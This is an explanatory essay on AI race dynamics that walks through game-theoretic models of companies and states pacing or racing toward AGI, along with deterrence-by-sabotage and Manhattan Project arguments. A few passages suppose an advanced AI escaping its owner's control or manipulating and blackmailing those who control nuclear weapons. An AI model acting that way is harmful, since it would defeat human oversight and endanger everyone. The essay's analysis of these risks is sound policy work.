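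A company will find it hard to break away from a rival that is level with it. As soon as one pulls ahead, the other races at the same top speed, so the lead can't grow. A company that abandons pacing therefore gets roughly what it would get if both raced.

Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and both companies discount the future at *r* = 0.3 a year. Suppose also that the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold. If both companies pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1 a year, and their future profits are worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5 times current annual profit. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2 a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so their future profits are worth 1/(0.3 + λ − 0.2) = 1/(0.1 + λ) times current annual profit. Pacing together is worth more when λ is above 0.1, which is about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster a year.

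This only compares what the companies get when they move together. To find what each would do alone, Fudenberg and Koh check whether either could gain by changing its own strategy. They find two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, which are 0.1 and 0.25 in this example.

| Hazard λ | Both pace | Both race | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.7 | Racing only |
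| 0.2 | 5 | 3.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.4 | 5 | 2 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 0.1, two companies that have reached the threshold can't keep pacing forever. Either could race alone and be sure of at least the joint racing value, because its rival can at most match its speed.

When the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium because a company that stops pacing sets off a race that it likes less. Racing is also an equilibrium, because a company that slows down while a level rival keeps racing loses profit without reducing the danger. A leader has more influence because it can hold the frontier at the threshold until the rival catches up. But at a hazard of 0.2, a leader with a long lead over a rival that would never slow down gets a payoff of only about 2.9 from pacing, compared with 3.3 from racing.

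The loss from slowing down alone can be small. In one of the paper's examples, also in the middle range, the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, then races once the rival catches up. The leader ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

Above 0.25, a leader prefers to pace even if its rival never will. By pacing, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)α, or 0.25 a year, and avoids the hazard for as long as its lead lasts. Racing in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium. "Pacing only" slightly overstates the result, though, because other equilibria may include some racing.

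The outcome also depends on where the companies start. With a hazard of 0.2, two evenly matched companies already above the threshold would pause if safety work needed less than about 1.6 years to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing indefinitely. Even a 1.6-year pause would carry about a 28 percent chance of disaster.

The companies can also sustain pacing with a simpler plan, the conditional strategy from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works if pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together and the hazard is low enough to make the threat of racing believable.

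But threats can also support riskier arrangements. For some hazards in the middle range, the companies earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. In the worked example, this is possible when the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.2. Two companies that cooperated to maximise profit might therefore choose to stay above the safety threshold.

### Why faster safety work may not end the race

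Faster safety work makes pacing easier to sustain because pacing companies can move faster and so give up less by not racing. With a constant hazard, both cutoffs contain the factor 1 − *g* and shrink towards zero as *g* approaches 1. Whatever the hazard, fast enough safety work would end the equilibrium in which both companies always race.

A constant hazard is a special case, though. It jumps to its full value as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, even if safety work is only slightly behind. If the hazard is instead κ times the distance between the frontier and the threshold, it builds up more slowly when safety work is faster, because two racing companies pull away from the threshold at speed 1 − *g*. Faster safety work then reduces both the benefit of racing and the danger when both companies race.

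With the same α, β and *r* as before, and *g* at 0.5, racing is an equilibrium if κ is below about 0.25. This cutoff falls as *g* approaches 1, but only to 0.05. So if κ is 0.04, racing remains an equilibrium as long as safety work is slower than full-speed development.

Safety work still helps. When κ is 0.04 and *g* is 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium of the two strategies, and it carries a 63 percent chance of disaster over ten years. Raising *g* to 0.95 makes pacing an equilibrium as well. If the companies race anyway, the chance of disaster over ten years falls to about 10 percent, because racing is now only slightly faster than pacing.

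### How far this applies to real companies

Each model assumes that the two companies are identical, which makes it easier for them to stop. The stopping rule in *Racing to Ruin* compares the hazard with a proportional gain, so a company with small profits has less reason to stop. An extra $1 billion a year is a 2 percent gain for a company that earns $50 billion and a 50 percent gain for one that earns $2 billion. The smaller company would continue at hazard levels where the larger one would stop, and a disaster would ruin both.

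More competitors may also weaken restraint. The backward argument in *Racing to Ruin* can hold for more than two companies, but only if each one stops when it sees the others stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that each of *N* companies counts only one *N*th of the hazard, which multiplies every private gain from speed by *N*.

Neither model lets new companies enter. A newcomer that is catching up would not add to the danger directly, because only the frontier affects the hazard. But it would take profit from the companies that had slowed down, and a leader that had waited for one rival might have to wait again for the next. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that restraint could backfire if a second company close to the frontier adds to the danger. A company that stopped would then make the race safer for those still in it, which might encourage them to continue longer.

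In the model, both companies also know the hazard, whereas real AI developers don't know it and disagree about it. In the worked example with the constant hazard, suppose one company thinks the hazard is 0.05 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The first expects to do better by racing, so it races. The second would prefer that both paced, but while they are level it can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so it races too, and the more optimistic company sets the pace. Experience might bring their estimates together, as releases do in the model by Choi and colleagues, but not if the first evidence is a disaster that ends the industry.

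*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that companies cannot speed up safety progress by putting more resources into it. If they could, a pacing company might move engineers from capabilities to safety, which would raise *g* and make pacing easier to sustain. But the safety threshold protects every company equally, so each would prefer that its rivals do the work.

In these models, companies hold back only to protect their own profits. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Some disasters could hurt a great many people and leave the developer in business, and the companies in these models have no reason to slow down to avoid them.

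Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to pace if they took some account of society's losses. In the worked example, with a constant hazard of 0.05, racing together is worth 6.7 times current annual profit and pacing together is worth 5. If each company also had to pay for harm to outsiders, racing would become the worse choice once the bill reached about 12 times its current annual profit, or about $230 billion for a company that earns $20 billion a year. A disaster that ended a whole industry would probably cost outsiders far more than that, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to take that cost into account.

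## The case that states are the real competitors

Models of company rivalry leave out the government, which could order a company to stop, take over its data centres or pay it to go faster. State-centred accounts predict that governments will step in once they understand what AI can do, and that companies will then no longer decide how fast it is developed.

1. Sufficiently advanced AI will decide which states are dominant, militarily and economically.
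2. A state can't safely leave that much power to a rival state or to private companies.
3. States will therefore fund, guard, direct or take over AI development.
4. The race that matters will then be between states.

The first step carries most of the weight, since a state has no need to take over an industry that is merely profitable.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. The essays are mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. He expects it soon after AGI, because AGI systems could take over AI research and speed it up.

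In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had at least as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, but its equipment was decades behind. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20- or 30-year gap between the two armies. He thinks such a lead might even allow a state to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them.

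In *Situational Awareness*, in the chapter "IV. The Project", Leopold Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for not leaving the development of superintelligence to companies. He argues that companies can't stop Chinese spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who has them to run a copy. A chief executive in control of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and competition might push companies to neglect safety. Aschenbrenner therefore accepts much of the case that company rivalry is dangerous, and treats it as a reason for the government to take charge.

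*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs. It also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and has recommended a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI. If the claim about spying is right, American research is already helping China, and a faster American programme with the same security would help it more.

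In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls the proposal the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner envisions a looser arrangement in which the government might hire AI companies as it hires Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud providers. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

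Aschenbrenner also draws on the original Manhattan Project to forecast when this will happen. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, but the committee that followed achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research. American officials ignored a British report of March 1941 for months, then began a full-scale effort that December. Aschenbrenner expects Washington to be similarly slow over AI and then to act suddenly, with a government project under way by 2027 or 2028. His prediction is hard to test in advance because he would expect the government to be inactive until shortly before the project begins.

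By December 2026, AI was doing much of the work of software engineers, China was a serious competitor and AI had become a major concern in Washington, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. The leading American companies had not merged and still ran their own research, but the period in which he expected a government project had not yet ended.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma may lead two states to race even if neither wants to attack the other. A state that arms to protect itself can't prove it will never use the weapons to attack, so its neighbour arms too. The first state then sees a better-armed neighbour and concludes it was right to worry.

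Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A border fortress, for example, protects the country behind it without threatening others. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and the same weapons can be used for both attack and defence.

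AI comes close to this worst case in at least one respect, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. Progress in AI is also hard for rivals to measure, as Sarah Kreps points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Satellites can spot missiles, but much of the progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters.

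It is less clear that AI favours attackers. Aschenbrenner expects it to, but the political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection, guesses that it would help defenders in a ground war. An advancing army has to cross open ground, where better sensors and targeting make it easier to hit.

The Cold War is the usual example of a security dilemma between two great powers. Kreps blames uncertainty about each side's capabilities and intentions for the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She fears a slow approach to AGI for the same reason, and thinks a quick race in which the rivals could see each other's progress might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the collection, thinks haste is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners.

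Aschenbrenner doubts that arms control could solve the problem. The arms agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. A side that secretly built a hundred more would have gained little, since the other could still destroy it. If both had given up all their weapons, secretly building a hundred would have been decisive. He argues that an agreement to hold back on superintelligence would be like total nuclear disarmament, because a state that cheated might gain an overwhelming lead within months.

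His alternative is for the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and use part of that time for safety work. Once China could see that it was going to lose, they would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for giving up its own project.

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that Aschenbrenner helps to create the threat he describes. It draws on securitisation theory, the idea that an issue becomes a matter of national security partly because influential people present it as one. The objection is serious if the race is a stag hunt, because persuading Washington that Beijing is bound to race could then be enough to make Washington race.

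### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner's plan also depends on China waiting while the United States builds a decisive lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would wait. They agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, but think this gives states a reason to stop one another from building it.

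Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence alone. If it succeeds, it can dominate its rivals, and if it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they have reason to disrupt the project before it finishes. They could hack it, sabotage it in secret or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Large data centres are hard to hide and have many parts that can break. If every state knows this, none should expect a bid for sole control to succeed, so none should attempt one.

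Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, so a state only needs to know that it has been attacked and by whom. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which means a state must know how close the rival is.

To keep such a system stable, states would have to be able to spy on each other's projects and make clear which actions would bring which response. They could also put data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would probably notice it and try to stop it.

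This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the labs, since a state can't deter a project it can't reach. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out that a state cannot both fully protect its AI industry from attack and leave it vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. A state could protect its models from theft by terrorists while leaving its power supply exposed to China, but it would be strange to ask a government to do this, and even stranger to ask the company that owns the data centre.

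The think tank IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction that deterrence will work into conditional steps. An American superintelligence would have to be able to leave China powerless, China would have to act to prevent it, and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war. If each step had a 70 percent chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be about 34 percent. Deterrence could therefore easily fail even if every step were likely.

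China might not want to sabotage American projects. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and count on being better at using them. Attacking American labs would then deprive China of research it could use.

The most practical difficulty is deciding when to act. Developers improve AI in many small steps, none of which is as obvious a trigger as a missile launch. A state that sets its threshold too low will attack ordinary commercial projects, while one that sets it too high may act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining such thresholds a "wicked" problem. Mueller adds that a clear red line lets a rival go right up to it safely. Rivals may also prefer small, deniable attacks, which are hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish.

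In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics of AI deterrence by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. They may be right that a superpower would want to act, but that doesn't mean it would recognise the danger in time.

Fear of being too late could also make a state rush its own project. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the nuclear analogy fails here. If the first state to build AGI could keep its monopoly indefinitely, a state might launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop its rival from launching first. Threats of sabotage would prevent this only if the threatened state expected them to work.

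### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. They conclude that a state that believes this should not race to build it.

One reason is the risk of war. If China believes that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it may see a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories as the smaller risk. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no rival to beat. The American project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have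 time for safety.

They also think the first owner would be likely to lose control of its system. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up or intervene, so no state would gain a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage therefore requires a sudden jump in capability, which leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control.

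The last danger is to democracy, because whoever ran a system capable of defeating China's armed forces would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters. A secret, hurried project would make that power harder to limit. Aschenbrenner worries about this too, but he expects government institutions to handle it better than a company would.

The argument about war is weaker than it looks, because states may come to understand superintelligence at different times. Aschenbrenner expects China to "wake up" to AGI at some point. A state that expected this of its rival might hurry to gain a lead before the rival took AGI seriously. Hurrying would still be risky, since a large American project is one of the things most likely to alert China.

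Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that would be right to race. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. The United States should therefore build, because building carries the lower risk.

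The numbers do not include the other dangers, however. If building carried a separate 15 percent chance of an equally bad war, the total chance of a terrible outcome would be 23.5 percent, and holding back would be the better choice. Holding back would also be better if inspections convinced the United States that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent.

They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that inspections therefore would not have to be perfect. They think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its huge data centres, but concede this would be harder if developers could spread the work across many sites or use much less computing power.

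The history of the atomic bomb gives their argument some support. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their case, points out that winning the race to the bomb gave the United States a monopoly only from 1945 to 1949. Soviet spies had obtained secrets from inside the Manhattan Project. For decades after the monopoly ended, a rival could destroy the United States, and during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even.

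### Would AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Both Aschenbrenner's plan and the reply in *The Manhattan Trap* assume that superintelligence could overcome a nuclear-armed state. Fearon thinks this is unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before launch or stop nearly all of them afterwards.

A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps going right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could also make the task harder by adding decoys or moving its missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Missile defence has similar problems. Missiles can change course at random, and a state whose missiles were blocked might smuggle bombs into its rival's cities.

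North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A country that used AI to multiply its wealth would face the same danger if it invaded a nuclear-armed state. Fearon concludes that the fear of China reaching AGI first does not justify an all-out race or an attack on Chinese labs. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

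He admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. He also leaves aside the danger that developers lose control of AI, so his argument removes one reason to race but doesn't show that advanced AI would be safe.

Governments might race even if Fearon is right, because they act on what they believe. Mueller warns that a state might attack if it wrongly thought a rival was about to gain the power to disarm it. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI. But he notes that the American government has fairly little influence on what people believe about AGI compared with companies that make bold claims to attract investors. If so, the companies help shape the race between states even when governments make the decisions.

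### A weapon that companies sell

The US government was the Manhattan Project's only customer, and no company sold atomic bombs when the project began. AI companies pay for much of their research with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers. A government that moved their best researchers to a secret site would have to replace that money or let the companies keep selling their products.

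Aschenbrenner argues that one company can serve both the government and civilian customers. Boeing built bombers for the American government and later used some of the same technology in its 707 airliner. It can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it can sell civilian jets to airlines. Similarly, he expects the government to keep the military uses of superintelligence for itself, while companies develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period is over.

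In a RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often nearly indistinguishable. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's armed forces. Inspectors who examined an AI model closely enough to rule out military use might also learn trade secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections reveal either too little to verify compliance or too much for states to accept.

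Katzke and Futerman think states could monitor a ban on superintelligence, but they agree that controlling AI in general would probably fail. Their view depends on states being able to distinguish a project to build superintelligence from ordinary commercial development. If companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, there may be no separate project for inspectors to find.

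AI may also spread through the economy as electricity did, with many countries using it and none gaining a decisive military advantage by being first. Katzke and Futerman accept that AGI could spread this way, which is one reason they write about superintelligence instead. If it did, the first step of the state-centred argument would fail. Governments would still have reasons to support their AI industries, but much less reason to take them over.

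Vaynman and Volpe think private companies may be as important as states in deciding how AI spreads. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry digital markers or run on separate hardware, so that others could tell it apart from civilian systems. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. The cartel could also protect its members from new competitors, which would give companies a commercial reason to support it even if it did not make war less likely.

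## Formal models of a race between two states

Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a stag hunt, while Aschenbrenner expects any agreement between them to be unstable. Which view is right depends partly on how large the shared danger is compared with the prize. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces that comparison to a single inequality.

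### One inequality, two games

In RAND's model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets *B*, which covers the gains from adopting a technology its rival built.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control or a war between great powers.

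Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. Two countries at the baseline pace each expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − *c* = 7.6 − *c*, and its slower rival expects 4.4 − *c*. If both accelerate, each expects 6 − *c*.

Accelerating against a rival at baseline therefore pays if 7.6 − *c* is more than 6, which means *c* is below 1.6. For any values of the payoffs, the test is whether

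(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The first bracket is how much accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first, and the second is how much more first place is worth than second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if their product is larger than *c* and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 6.6 for the faster, 3.4 for the slower | 4.6 for the faster, 1.4 for the slower |
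| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

When *c* is 1, a country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. When *c* is 3, it does better at baseline if its rival is also at baseline, since 6 is more than 4.6. But if its rival accelerates, it still does better by accelerating, since 3 is more than 1.4.

### Why a larger cost doesn't rule out a race

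In this model, both countries accelerating is an equilibrium however large *c* is. Once one country accelerates, both will lose *c* whatever the other does. Accelerating too only changes the other country's chance of coming first, raising it from 30 to 50 percent, which adds 1.6 to its expected payoff.

A larger *c* reduces how much the countries need to trust each other. Accelerating always gains a country 1.6, but it loses *c* only if the rival would have stayed at baseline. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* should hold back too if *qc* is more than 1.6. It must be at least 53 percent sure of its rival when *c* is 3, but only 10 percent sure when *c* is 16. When *c* is 1, it should accelerate even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

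Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when *c* is very large because the model makes the debatable assumption that both countries incur *c* if either accelerates, even if the careful one builds AGI first. If they incurred *c* only when a country that had accelerated came first, a country that held back would have a 30 percent chance of winning and preventing the disaster. With the other numbers unchanged, mutual racing would then stop being an equilibrium once *c* was above about 5.3.

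Abraham and colleagues also mention the possibility that two countries accelerating would be more dangerous than one. If the second country's acceleration added more than 1.6 to the cost, that country would do better to hold back, and the racing equilibrium would again disappear.

They also assume that both countries have the same payoffs, although they cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the best models and China more about putting them to use. Suppose *B* is 6 for China, because it is good at adopting what others build, and still 2 for the United States. China's threshold is then 0.8, so when *c* is 1 it would prefer to hold back if the United States did. The United States would accelerate anyway, and China's best reply would be to accelerate too, so one country with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is enough to start the race.

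### Waiting for AGI

Repeated play can support restraint in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, but AGI might arrive and end the game. In each round of RAND's second model, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI.

In the simpler version, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. Let *m* be how much more a country earns per round when both are at baseline than when it accelerates alone. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

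((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *m*.

When *c* is 1, the square bracket is 0.6. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is about 0.07. Restraint then holds if careful development earns just 0.07 more per round, perhaps because hurried products fail more often.

Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of AGI in each round among the conditions that make cooperation easier, because interim returns then matter more. But a low chance helps only if those returns favour restraint. Suppose *c* is 3 and a country earns 0.5 more per round by accelerating alone. If AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, the country holds back, because the danger outweighs the extra income. If the chance is only 10 percent, the country can expect nine rounds of extra income before AGI arrives, so it accelerates. A distant AGI could therefore make the race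 harder to stop if accelerating earns more in the meantime.

In the other version, the countries can respond to each other. Both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose interim returns are the same whatever they do. A country that breaks the arrangement has a better chance of coming first only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. It pays *c* whenever AGI arrives, because by then at least one country is accelerating. Restraint therefore holds if

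*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

When *c* is 1, this holds as long as AGI has less than a 62.5 percent chance of arriving in each round. The same numbers gave a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. If a country takes an extra round to notice that its rival has accelerated, the limit falls to about 39 percent. A sudden jump to AGI is dangerous in this model because it could happen before a rival can respond.

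### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

The countries in RAND's model start level. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, one state can be ahead, and the race is for superintelligence. Four quantities determine what the two states do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and other resources.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and leaves the loser with 1 − *W*.
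- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states. It can be more than 1, so a disaster can be worse than winning is good.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead.

Each state either races or pauses. The chance of disaster is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. Racing is equivalent to adding 0.15 to a state's capability. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

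In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state still wins when both pause. The pause they present as a moratorium is therefore closer to a slow, completely safe race than to a ban.

If two states are level, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state whose rival pauses can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing, and it does better to race unless *C* is above 1.59. If its rival races, it does better to race too unless *C* is above 8.86. These two thresholds give three of what Roussel and colleagues call "worlds".

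| Cost of losing control, *C* | World | What the two states do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Preemption | Both race |
| 1.59 to 8.86 | Trust | Both pause or both race |
| Above 8.86 | Safe Harmony | Both pause |

The middle world is a stag hunt. Safe Harmony is impossible in RAND's basic model because a careful country can't prevent a disaster once its rival has accelerated. In this model, a careful country can still prevent one by winning the race.

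The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when there is a gap between the states. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and *C* is 2. With that gap, the leader wins 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. The table below gives the leader's expected payoff first.

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

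The leader does better by pausing, whether the laggard races or pauses, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only make its own victory dangerous. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, and the chance of disaster is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

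In this example, the leader's restraint makes the world safer even though the laggard takes advantage of it. However, the leader's expected payoff is only 0.51, compared with 0.88 if the laggard also paused.

A smaller prize can lead the laggard to pause. Both states would pause if *W* were 0.6 instead of 1, or if *W* stayed at 1 and *C* rose above 3.56. If *C* fell below 1.35, the leader would join the race.

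More uncertainty also helps. When two states are level, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16, because extra speed is less likely to decide the outcome. One state always wins in the formula, so σ measures how much luck affects which one, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all.

They think states increasingly see losing control as costly, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence is a weak guide to how governments value *C*, because much of it concerns researchers and the public, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

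### Laggards that gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait to learn more about a technology before they use it, unlike the models so far. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may reach the next level by chance in any period. It can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

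The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, *e* stands for enmity. It is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A simplified example with invented odds shows when a laggard gambles on deploying. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of losing if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40 percent chance of winning, 40 percent of losing and 20 percent of causing a disaster. When *e* is 0.3, waiting is worth −0.27 and deploying is worth −0.32, so it waits. When *e* is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.54 and deploying is worth −0.44, so it deploys.

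Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, provided that enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have some hope of winning. Such a laggard gambles by deploying while it is behind, but if it caught up, it would have a reasonable chance of winning without the gamble. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not deploy until it catches up, so the close race is more dangerous.

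In some models of patent races, a firm that falls far enough behind drops out and saves its research budget, but a state that drops out of a race still has to live with a hostile winner.

Making a technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If each deployment of the most powerful version a state can build has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, both states deploy it immediately. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits as well. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore encourage both states to stop waiting and make the race more dangerous overall. Further safety improvements would then reduce the danger.

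Stafford and colleagues chose the safest equilibrium wherever there was more than one, so real states could do worse.

### When the rival is already racing

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan models two sovereign states, each of which can deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Tan applies the idea that a shared loss cancels out of each player's decision, and calculates how valuable AGI must be for a state to prefer going first and how valuable it must be for going first to be worth doing at all.

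Suppose that deploying AGI costs 1, that it is safe with 60 percent probability, that a disaster costs each state 20, and that the winner takes everything. A state prefers going first to letting its rival go first if AGI is worth more than about 1.7, but it expects to gain from going first only if AGI is worth more than 15. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 10, the expected payoff is −3 from going first and −8 from letting the rival go first.

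A worse disaster makes the suicide region larger without making either state more cautious. For example, doubling the harm from a disaster to 40 raises the upper threshold from 15 to about 28 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

Nuclear deterrence differs from a race to deploy AGI because a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The more destructive a war would be, the more a state has to lose by striking first. A state that holds back from deploying AGI has no such protection if its rival deploys a dangerous system.

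Fear of disaster may even encourage a state to hurry. Suppose the state in the example thinks its rival's AGI would be safe only 50 percent of the time. Letting the rival go first is now worth −10 instead of −8, so the state has more reason to go first, and that reason is stronger the worse a disaster would be. Tan calls this a "saviour premium". If each state believes it is the more careful one, both will hurry.

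This seems to contradict RAND's finding that a large enough shared cost makes restraint stable. Tan explains that RAND models the choice before a race begins, when each country can still hope the other will hold back, while Tan's own model starts with the race under way. In RAND's terms, Tan considers only the case in which the rival accelerates, and in that case *c* makes no difference in either model. As with companies, the result changes if each state expects the other to respond to restraint with restraint.

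Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models sabotage between the United States and China. The two countries' economies grow fastest if they cooperate, but the single-round game is a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep states from bidding for sole control of superintelligence, but in Root's basic game both countries carry out the sabotage and are poorer as a result.

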